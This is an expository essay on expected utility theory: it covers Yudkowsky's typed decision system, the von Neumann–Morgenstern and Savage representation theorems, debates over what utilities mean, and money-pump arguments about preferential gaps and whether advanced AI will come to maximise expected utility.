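# Specifying an agent by outcomes, actions and a utility function, and what that leaves out

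## The decision system and its parts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it cares about the outcome but can't be sure what each choice will lead to. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a patient weighing an operation, a firm or a chess program. Under the central rule of the dominant theory, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a number for how good it is. It then averages the numbers for each option, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and takes the option with the highest average. That average is the option's expected utility, and an agent that always follows the rule is called an expected utility maximiser.

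Textbooks usually present the rule as a formula. In a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, wrote it more like a computer program. A program has to declare the type of each part and its inputs and outputs, details that a reader can skip over in a formula. Yudkowsky's version has two lists, two functions and two procedures. His example is a person who must decide whether to give penicillin to her sister, who has flesh-eating pneumonia.

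| Part | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes (a list) | nothing | every way things might turn out | sister lives; sister dies |
| Actions (a list) | nothing | every option open to the agent | administer penicillin; don't |
| Utility function, U | an outcome | a real number | lives: 1; dies: 0 |
| Conditional probability function, P | an action | a probability for each outcome | administer: lives 0.9, dies 0.1; don't: lives 0.3, dies 0.7 |
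| Expected utility, EU (a procedure) | an action | a real number | 0.9; 0.3 |
| Choose (a procedure) | the list of actions | one action | administer penicillin |

The outcomes in the table are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so exactly one of them will occur. Each outcome describes how things turn out in as much detail as the agent cares about. An action counts as a single unit even if it takes many steps to carry out. For each action, the probabilities of the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Utilities can be negative or arbitrarily large.

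In programming, a value's type records what kind of thing it is, and so what a program may do with it. A hospital's software might store a patient's age and room number, both of which could be 47. Adding them would be nonsense, and if the programmer has given them different types, trying to do so produces an error. Yudkowsky writes the type of the utility function as Outcome → Utility, meaning that it takes an outcome and returns a utility. The conditional probability function has the type Action → Outcome → Probability. It takes an action and returns another function, which takes an outcome and returns a probability. Yudkowsky also treats utility, which belongs to outcomes, and expected utility, which belongs to actions, as different types, even though both are real numbers. He compares them to whole numbers and decimals in a language that never converts one into the other automatically.

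In notation, with *a* for an action and *o* for an outcome, the first procedure is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the Σ is an instruction to add up over every outcome on the list, and P(*o* | *a*) reads "the probability of *o* given *a*". The second procedure returns whichever action has the largest EU. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility in the same form, and adds that when several actions tie for first place, any of them will do.

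### Working the example, and breaking it

For the sister with pneumonia the sums are short:

EU(administer) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(don't) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So the system returns "administer penicillin". The two results look like survival chances only because the utilities are 1 and 0. If the utilities were 60 and −40, the expected utilities would be 50 and −10, and the choice would be the same. In general, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which action the system chooses.

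What would change it? With only two outcomes, the gap between the two actions factors neatly:

EU(administer) − EU(don't) = [P(lives | administer) − P(lives | don't)] × [U(lives) − U(dies)]

The first bracket, 0.6, represents the agent's beliefs, and the second, 1, represents its values. Reversing the sign of either one alone reverses the choice. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. That person loves the sister just as much but withholds the drug. An agent with accurate medical beliefs that wants the sister dead also withholds it. If both signs are reversed, the product is positive again, so an agent that wants her dead and wrongly believes that penicillin kills gives the injection, just as a loving sibling with accurate beliefs does.

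In this example it makes no difference how much better survival is than death, so long as it is better. With three outcomes, the sizes of the differences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry considers whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The utility function must therefore contain more information than a ranking, and how an agent's preferences could supply that information is a separate problem.

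Changing the list of outcomes or actions can also reverse a choice. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that saving the sister leads to a black hole swallowing the Earth. With only "lives" and "dies" available, the system cannot distinguish that outcome from her simply surviving. A third outcome, "sister lives and the Earth is destroyed", could be added with a utility of −1,000. If the agent sees one chance in a thousand of it when she gets penicillin and none when she doesn't, the expected utility of administering the drug falls to 0.899 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.101, below the 0.3 for withholding it. If there is no penicillin in the house, administering it drops off the list of actions and the system returns the other action. If a better drug exists but isn't on the list, the system will never choose it, because Choose only returns listed actions.

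Even the averaging can be replaced, for example with a cautious rule that judges each action by its worst possible outcome. The sister might die with or without the drug, so both actions score 0 and the rule ranks them equally, although one triples her chance of living.

### Where the parts come from

Yudkowsky was restating an old theory. In their 1654 letters about games of chance, Pascal and Fermat averaged sums of money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money instead, since the same sum is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Economists took a long time to accept this. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, recounts that two leading nineteenth-century economists, William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall, agreed with Bernoulli that extra money is worth less to the rich, but rejected averaging utilities because they saw no way to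 separate the pleasure of gambling from the utility of the prizes.

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey avoided this problem in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He derived people's utilities and degrees of belief from their preferences instead of asking people to report them. Economists mostly ignored the essay for twenty years. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did not cite it in 1944, when they showed that preferences meeting certain conditions yield a utility function if the probabilities are already given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences too, and he acknowledged that Ramsey had done so first.

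Most textbooks follow Savage in listing *states* as well as actions and outcomes. States are ways the world might be that are outside the agent's control, and Yudkowsky's system has no separate list of them. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 if the boat is sound and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 100 either way, so the boat has an expected utility of 110, against 100 for home. Yudkowsky includes the states in the conditional probability function, so "the boat has an even chance of being sound" becomes "given that I choose the boat, I have an even chance of a year without storm damage". This is closer to the approach of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1965 for probabilities that depend on the action, since what an agent does can make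 a state more or less likely.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a person or machine "maximises expected utility" could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may provide very little support for another.

This description of an agent can be a claim about how the agent is built: it contains a utility function and a set of probabilities, calculates with them, and acts on the result. A program that followed Yudkowsky's six parts line by line would qualify. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes this from the weaker claim that an agent acts *as if* it were built this way, meaning that its choices all come out best under some utility function and some set of probabilities. A man who gives his sister penicillin because the doctor told him to, without calculating anything, fits the weaker description.

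The injection is consistent with both a devoted sibling who has accurate beliefs and a murderous one who has mistaken beliefs, and the act alone doesn't show which of them gave it. More observations would rule out some explanations, but perhaps not all but one. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) notes that without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Thoma adds that preferences that allow an expected utility description may also allow quite different descriptions, so the existence of an expected utility description is weak evidence about what is going on inside the agent.

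Which of the two claims people intend depends partly on their profession. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically regard utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real, while economists regard them only as a way of representing preferences. Ramsey first treated degrees of belief as something for psychologists to measure, but in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he recast them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Observation can count against either claim, and for human beings it often does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the theory predicts people's decisions badly in many real situations.

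Bad predictions don't undermine the claim that an agent *ought* to choose this way. Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics*, described his subject as a "highly idealized" rational person and asked readers to test each principle by imagining how they would react if they caught themselves violating it. Someone who would want to correct the lapse accepts the principle, however often they lapse. The standard applies to an agent's means, not its ends. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so even a would-be murderer can fully meet the standard. The standard also doesn't require anyone to calculate. Thoma observes that a choice reached by a rule of thumb can be rational according to the theory, and that people who are bad at the calculations may choose better by using one.

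The advice to maximise expected utility is awkward, though, for anyone who thinks utilities merely summarise preferences. If an agent's preferences meet the conditions for having a utility function, then acting on them already is maximising expected utility, and the advice adds nothing. If they don't meet the conditions, there is no utility function to maximise. According to Thoma, such theorists respond by saying that an agent ought to have preferences that meet the conditions. Those who take utility to be something real, such as strength of desire, can keep the simpler advice to maximise. On their view, a person who loves her sister, believes the figures in the table and still withholds the drug has plainly made a mistake.

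The last claim is a forecast that agents will come to choose as expected utility maximisers do, whatever they are like now. Bales examines an argument of this kind about advanced AI, which he traces to Yudkowsky and to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to the argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory is open to a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. A highly capable system would not let that happen, so it will behave like a maximiser. Bales thinks the argument fails as it stands and that better versions may be available. Levine argues more loosely that competition selects over time for agents that maximisation describes well, "even if they were not designed that way". Both arguments are about how well maximisation will describe agents in the future, so neither, if it worked, would establish that the agents had a utility function written inside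 them.

The system is impractical as a blueprint for building an agent because its list of actions grows too large. Most plans have many steps, and the system can represent a plan only by counting the whole sequence as a single action. With ten possible acts at each of twenty steps, the list has 10²⁰ entries. In Yudkowsky's example, one possible first act is to shoot off one's own foot. A human planner rejects that act once and never considers the plans that begin with it. The system treats every plan as a separate action, so it computes an expected utility for each of the 10¹⁹ plans that begin with the gunshot. Yudkowsky concedes that the sketch is "not an efficient way to compute decisions in the real world", and adds that if it were, people would just build an AI from it.

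## How preferences yield a utility function

The utilities in the penicillin and umbrella examples were given, but hardly anyone can tell by introspection that staying dry with free hands is worth 10 rather than 8. Decision theorists instead ask which of two options a person prefers, which people can report or show by choosing. If the preferences are consistent in certain ways, they determine the utilities almost completely.

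A utility function gives each outcome a single number, rather than separate scores for money, duty, comfort, family and whatever else a person cares about. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Utility*, a chapter of his lecture notes on decision theory, points out that someone facing a decision has to make one choice. She can't act one way on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so she has to weigh all her motives against each other somehow. The number represents the result of that weighing, however messy the psychology, though Schwarz grants that its precision is an idealisation. This is a good reason to expect an overall ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't yet show that one number can stand for an outcome in every gamble that might lead to it.

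### The standard gamble

Suppose a patient has an infection that can end in full recovery, lasting damage or death, and she ranks them in that order. We give recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. To find the utility of lasting damage, we ask her to choose between living with the damage for certain and a gamble that brings full recovery with probability *p* and otherwise death. She takes the gamble when *p* is 0.99 but prefers the damage when *p* is 0.1. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, lasting damage has a utility of 0.8. For a patient who is indifferent at 0.3, its utility is 0.3, much closer to that of death. This method is called the standard gamble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory* (revised 2025) traces the idea to Ramsey and then to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

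Her doctor now offers two treatments. Surgery gives her a 0.7 chance of full recovery and a 0.3 chance of death. A drug gives her a 0.9 chance of surviving with lasting damage and a 0.1 chance of death.

EU(surgery) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

EU(drug) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

The drug scores slightly higher than surgery. If she had been indifferent at 0.75 instead of 0.8, the drug would have scored 0.675 and surgery would have scored higher.

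She can reach the same answer without taking averages. She considers lasting damage exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.8 chance of recovery and a 0.2 chance of death. If she replaces the damage with that gamble, the drug offers a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of recovery and a 0.28 chance of death, while surgery offers 0.70 and 0.30. Both options now involve only recovery and death, and the drug has the better odds. The drug's expected utility of 0.72 is therefore the chance of recovery in a gamble between recovery and death that she considers just as good as the drug.

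### The theorem and its proof

That shortcut assumed, among other things, that the swap was harmless and that an exact point of indifference existed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a set of conditions on preferences that guarantees all of these assumptions.

Their conditions concern lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Surgery is a lottery, and so is an outcome that is certain, such as lasting damage. For two lotteries L and N, the mixture *p*L + (1 − *p*)N is the lottery that runs L with probability *p* and N otherwise. The agent judges a mixture only by the final probability of each outcome, and has preferences over every possible lottery on the listed outcomes.

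| Condition | What it requires | What it contributes to the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any L and M, the agent finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both | If neither of two lotteries is better, they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N | The outcomes form an order with no cycles, and comparisons carry over along a chain |
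| Continuity | If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of them is worse | An exact point of indifference exists for each outcome |
| Independence | L is at least as good as M if and only if *p*L + (1 − *p*)N is at least as good as *p*M + (1 − *p*)N, for any N and any *p* above 0 | A higher chance of a better outcome is an improvement, and swapping an outcome for an equally good gamble changes nothing |

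The theorem is that, for a finite list of outcomes, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a real number, such that for any two lotteries L and M

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

Here L(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery L, so each sum is an expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems.

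*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) breaks the proof into small steps for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its continuity axiom needs correcting because it also applies when two of the three lotteries are equally good. Together with independence, this rules out any agent who prefers one lottery to another. The steps are valid with the strict version in the table, and the patient's case is enough to illustrate them.

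Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. Since the list is finite, it has a best outcome, here recovery, and a worst, death. (If the agent finds every outcome equally good, they can all have a utility of 0 and the proof is over.)

The patient should prefer a 0.72 chance of recovery to a 0.70 chance when the alternative is death. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the two gambles have the same outcome in 98, with recovery in 70 and death in 28. In the other 2, the first gamble brings recovery and the second brings death. The patient prefers recovery to death, and by independence the 98 shared cases don't affect that preference, so the patient prefers the first gamble.

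As the chance of recovery in the standard gamble rises from 0 to 1, the gamble goes from worse than lasting damage to better. Since every increase is an improvement, it crosses over only once. At the crossover point, the gamble can't be better than the damage, because by continuity it would still be better with a little more chance of death, and the crossover would have to be lower. The same argument in reverse shows that it can't be worse. Since neither is better, completeness implies that they are equally good. The chance of recovery at that point, 0.8 for this patient, is the utility of the damage.

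Some patients would break the continuity condition by preferring recovery to damage but refusing any risk of death, however small, to escape the damage. Such a patient's utility for damage would have to be less than the 1 she gives to recovery but at least as large as every number below 1, and no real number meets both requirements.

The last step is the swap from the treatment example. In any lottery, we replace the outcomes, one at a time, with equally good gambles between the best outcome and the worst. By independence, each replacement leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the chance of the best is Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*). Between two lotteries reduced this way, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome, and by transitivity it has the same preference between the original lotteries.

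So independence makes one number per outcome enough. If lasting damage seemed worse to the patient when full recovery had also been possible, a gamble that matched the damage on its own might not match it inside a larger lottery, and the 0.8 could not be used there. People do violate independence in experiments, and whether they are making a mistake is a separate dispute.

### Scale and zero point

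Giving recovery a 1 and death a 0 was arbitrary. The table below compares the patient's original utilities with two replacements.

| | *u* | 10*u* + 5 | *u*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full recovery | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Lasting damage | 0.8 | 13 | 0.64 |
| Death | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected utility of surgery | 0.70 | 12.0 | 0.70 |
| Expected utility of the drug | 0.72 | 12.2 | 0.576 |

Replacing *u* with 10*u* + 5 keeps the drug ahead, as does multiplying *u* by any positive number and adding any constant. Squaring *u* keeps the outcomes in the same order but puts surgery ahead, so the squared function represents different preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also establishes that if two functions both represent an agent's preferences through their averages, one is *a* times the other plus *b*, for some positive *a* and some *b*. Once the best and worst outcomes have their numbers,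 the agent's points of indifference determine the rest. Lasting damage must be eight tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, whether the scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 15. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing in the size of a degree and the position of zero.

We learn something about the patient from a statement about utility only if the statement stays true when the scale changes. "Death has a utility of zero" is true in the first column but not the second. "Recovery is 1.25 times as good as damage" is also true only in the first column, since 15 is about 1.15 times 13. Comparisons between gaps stay true when the scale changes. The gap between death and damage is four times the gap between damage and recovery on both scales (0.8 to 0.2, and 8 to 2).

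Utilities derived from preferences can't be compared between people. Two patients could have identical preferences, both indifferent at 0.8, although one would be overjoyed to recover and the other sees recovery as only the least bad outcome. If a hospital has one course of treatment that would take either of them from damage to recovery, we can't tell from their utility functions who would gain more. Multiplying one patient's utilities by 10 would make her gain look bigger without changing her preferences. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

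### Getting probabilities out of bets

The patient's doctor supplied her probabilities, but often nobody can do that. The *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit when the outcome depends on the weather. Even with good statistics, she has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. Savage's theorem covers agents like her, and derives both their probabilities and their utilities from their preferences.

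Savage's agent has preferences among acts. An act is described by the outcome it leads to in each state of the world, without any probabilities. Lara Buchak repeats his example of a cook deciding whether to add a sixth egg that may be rotten, in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*. Adding the egg is the act that leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it isn't.

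We can find out which of two events an agent thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one would win her a fixed prize. Suppose the mountaineer would rather get $100 if tomorrow is clear than get $100 if it isn't. Then she thinks clear weather is more likely than not. Savage defined thinking one event more likely than another as having this kind of preference.

Repeated coin tosses provide a scale for turning such comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the mountaineer doesn't care which sequence carries a prize, she treats them all as equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose she would rather get $100 if the day is clear than if any of 716 sequences comes up, but with 717 sequences she would rather have the $100 depend on the tosses. Her probability for a clear day then lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.70. More tosses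 would narrow the range. One of Savage's conditions guarantees that events can always be divided this finely.

The mountaineer's choice between bets shows which event she thinks more likely only if other conditions also hold. The prize must be worth the same to her whichever event she wins it on. If the prize were a day's climbing, she might bet on clear weather even if she expected rain. The size of the prize also must not affect which event she would rather bet on.

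Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent choosing between two acts ignores the states in which they have the same outcome. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a race between three horses, A, B and C. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins must keep that preference if both bets also pay $100 when C wins. Otherwise she could judge A more likely to win than B, but "B or C" more likely than "A or C". No probabilities could match those judgments, because the chance of C adds the same amount to both sides.

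Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had used betting prices instead. In Pawitan and Lee's version, John names a price for a bet that pays $100 if a politician wins re-election, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the bet and which sells it. Suppose John's probability is 0.25, which makes the bet worth $25 to him. If he names $10, he may have to sell at that price, and if he names $40, he may have to buy at that price, so he names $25. But the method assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to John, which is reasonable only when the stakes are small. Savage's comparisons don't need that assumption, because both options in each comparison offer the same prize.

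Once he had the probabilities, Savage could treat each act as a lottery and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to get the utilities. An agent who meets his conditions has exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is fixed apart from its scale and zero point. The conditions require the agent to have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could carry out. Jeffrey's theory doesn't have this requirement, but it determines the probabilities less precisely.

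### What the numbers are numbers of

Both theorems support only the weaker, "as if" description of an agent. The patient need not have the number 0.8 in her head, or have chosen the drug because 0.72 is more than 0.70.

The 0.8 isn't an amount of pleasure either. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill tended to treat utility and pleasure as the same thing. Schwarz distinguishes them using the examples of a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Their utility functions represent whatever motivates them, which need not be their own pleasure or welfare.

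The utilities also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose a man prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. His utility for $100 must then be more than halfway from his utility for $50 to his utility for $150. That holds whether extra money matters less to him as he gets more of it or he simply dislikes gambling. This is close to the problem that discouraged Jevons and Marshall from averaging utilities, and the theorem doesn't solve it, because it gives a single number that reflects both effects.

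Many philosophers have nevertheless gone further. Some use these theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, and others use them to justify the rule of maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls the arguments based on these theorems the most compelling ones for that rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems can do neither.

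They begin by noting that representing something in a certain way doesn't make it so. A cash machine, for example, could be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser, acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him the old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

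A defender who wants to treat the representation as a description of someone's mind has to add an assumption linking the two, and Meacham and Weisberg think every candidate fails. One candidate is the factual claim that people's preferences meet the theorem's conditions and that the resulting numbers describe their beliefs and desires. The evidence is against this. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A defender could say instead that the numbers are roughly right, but psychologists have rival theories, just as abstract, that predict choices better. A defender could also limit the claim to people whose preferences do meet the conditions, but there is no evidence about such people either way. The last option is to make the assumption true by definition, so that "utility" just means whatever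 number the theorem delivers. It is then unclear why anyone should care about utility, since the word is no longer tied to what people want.

The justification of the rule has the same gap. Even if everyone's preferences ought to meet the conditions, it follows at most that everyone ought to be *representable* as a maximiser of expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He still meets this standard if the rest of his behaviour fits that of some puritan who maximises expected utility.

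Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects to defining probabilities and utilities in terms of preferences. People ordinarily use probabilities and utilities to work out what to prefer, but under that definition they could never use the calculation to correct their preferences. Easwaran therefore starts with probabilities and utilities, adds a modest principle about when one act is clearly better than another and some rules about when two acts are equally good, and proves that the resulting preferences are consistent. Some pairs of acts remain unranked in his theory, and he leaves open whether they should.

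Buchak notes that constructivists, the philosophers who define utility by preference, need not regard it as a fiction. Some hold that utility is a real psychological state, like strength of desire, and that its role in shaping preferences is part of what makes it that state. Starting from preferences also lets critics and defenders of the theory argue about the four conditions one by one, and check whether a person meets them without asking her to assign numbers by introspection.

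As for correcting people, Buchak suggests looking at a person's preferences as a whole. Consider someone who usually takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, but leaves it at home one day when she is almost certain it will rain. We would naturally conclude that she dislikes getting wet more than she dislikes carrying an umbrella, and that she made a mistake that day. Buchak would take the coherent set of preferences closest to her actual ones and derive her utilities from it. She then has a utility function of her own, and can fail to maximise it. The same would be true of Jones if he had spent years seeking out good whisky.

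This answers the charge that the rule can't be broken, but it depends heavily on what "closest" means. Buchak allows that this might depend on what the person says, or on what she would endorse when clear-headed, but anyone who relies on that is no longer working from preferences alone. Easwaran had already doubted that there is a principled way to pick out the preferences that define a person's utilities, or a reason to correct the rest to fit those and not the other way round. Suppose the patient says that she is indifferent at 0.8 and then chooses surgery. Her preferences break at least one of the four conditions, so no utility function fits all her preferences. Either the surgery or the 0.8 may be the mistake, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't help her decide which to change.

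## Whether agents must meet the conditions, and whether they do

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the patient no reason to want preferences that fit a utility function. Anyone who thinks the patient ought to change her preferences has to show that she loses something by keeping them.

The usual argument for this is that she will pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none. The standard demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her with a dominated result even though she knows all the trades in advance. Each condition needs its own pump, and some pumps work much better than others.

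### A pump for cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from 1955. A university offers a woman a full professorship at $5,000, but she could also be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate, because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large. The dean lets her swap full for assistant for $20, then assistant for associate for another $20, then associate for full for $20 more. She now has her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

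She can escape this version by thinking ahead. She knows that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the one before it means ending up as a full professor who is $60 poorer. She would rather be an assistant professor, so she makes one swap and stops. Gustafsson therefore moves the payment to the front. The dean now makes these offers, in this order:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
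2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If she reached the last offer, she would accept it, since she prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore make her an assistant professor, and she prefers associate to assistant, so she would accept that offer too. This means that if she refused to pay the $20, she would become an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor, even at a cost of $20, so she pays, although she could have kept the same job for nothing by refusing all three offers.

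If she resolved to refuse every offer, then at the last one she would have to turn down a job she prefers to the one she has. Gustafsson considers that irrational in itself, and even someone who disagrees must admit that it is an odd way to defend her preferences.

His argument, though, is only about whether her preferences are rational. He holds that this can't depend on which offers she happens to meet, so it makes no difference that few deans behave like this. He isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone who predicts that agents will lose their cyclic preferences has to show that as well.

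### Two ways of having no preference

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can violate this condition and still avoid every money pump.

Suppose a woman has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If we add a dollar to one of them, she prefers that one, which shows that she was indifferent between them. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may well still have no preference. If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which no utility function can represent. The function would have to give the album the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg with a dollar, so the egg would have the same utility with or without the dollar. But she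 prefers the egg with the dollar.

Making her choose doesn't remove the gap in her preferences. She might toss a coin, but people also do that when they are indifferent. An observer can tell a gap from indifference only by slightly improving one of the options.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. Here A is the egg, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The woman has A, and she knows from the start that a dealer will offer her B for it and, if she accepts, will then offer her A− for B. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both offers. She then has A−, although she could have kept A.

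Thornley points out that her preferences allow her to do this but don't require it. She could adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps B. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so the policy never requires her to act against a preference, whereas the professor would have to.

This holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Z and Y, which is worse than X. The policy requires her to take Z, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would be worse than X too, so turning down X could only have led to something worse, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have done it.

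### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley criticises the argument about advanced AI that Bales traced to Yudkowsky and Omohundro. People who make that argument often present its first step as mathematics, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none that proves that agents who violate the conditions are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and the one behind Jeffrey's theory, are not about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" theorems, about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete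 and transitive.

One critic responded with a small theorem that does start from money pumps. It concerns an agent that can name the price it would pay to move between any two situations, with a negative price if it would have to receive money. The theorem supposes that the agent never loses money overall on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must then demand money to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepts the theorem, but it only rules out cycles. It assumes completeness, because the agent is assumed to have a price for every move.

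The critic thought the disagreement was largely about wording, since nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in English. That is a fair point about how people describe theorems, but completeness is the condition in dispute, and leaving it out makes the argument look much stronger than it is.

### A pump that works on cautious agents

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump doesn't force anyone to pay. He thinks the woman's mistake was the first trade, in which she gave up A and risked ending up with A−. In his view, a rational agent must take something she can have now if refusing it might leave her with a worse version of it and can't lead to anything she prefers.

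This caution protects her from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson builds another pump that exploits it. The woman again starts with the egg, and she gets each offer only if she refused the previous one.

| Offer | She can swap the egg for | What she would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The egg minus $1 | Accept: refusing might leave her with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything she prefers |
| 2 | The egg minus $2 | Either: refusing would lead to the album |
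| 3 | The album | Accept: refusing might leave her with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything she prefers |
| 4 | The album minus $1 | Either: refusing would leave her with the egg |

She accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg that she could have kept for nothing.

Thornley's policy would protect her here too. If she has refused to lose $1 on the egg, she won't later agree to lose $2 on it, and if she has refused the album, she won't later take the album minus $1. She can therefore safely refuse at every stage, and she ends up with the egg or the album at full value.

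Gustafsson considers policies of this kind and denies that rationality requires them. Suppose the woman has reached the last offer. Her only reason for ruling out the album minus $1 was that she could have had the album itself, and she can't have it any more. If she has no preference between the two things she can still get, he sees nothing irrational in taking either. He assumes throughout that options that are no longer available don't affect what it is rational to choose now.

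That may be right about rationality, but it doesn't support the forecast about AI. Anyone who predicts that advanced systems will have complete preferences needs a reason to think they won't follow Thornley's policy. The policy has no downside by their own standards and keeps them out of these pumps, so they may follow it even if it is optional.

### Whether agents would fill their own gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a different reason to expect complete preferences. They argue that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them because it would do better if it did. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

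In their example, the two of them share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They can get stuck with mushroom because John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though the two swaps together would give them a pizza they both prefer.

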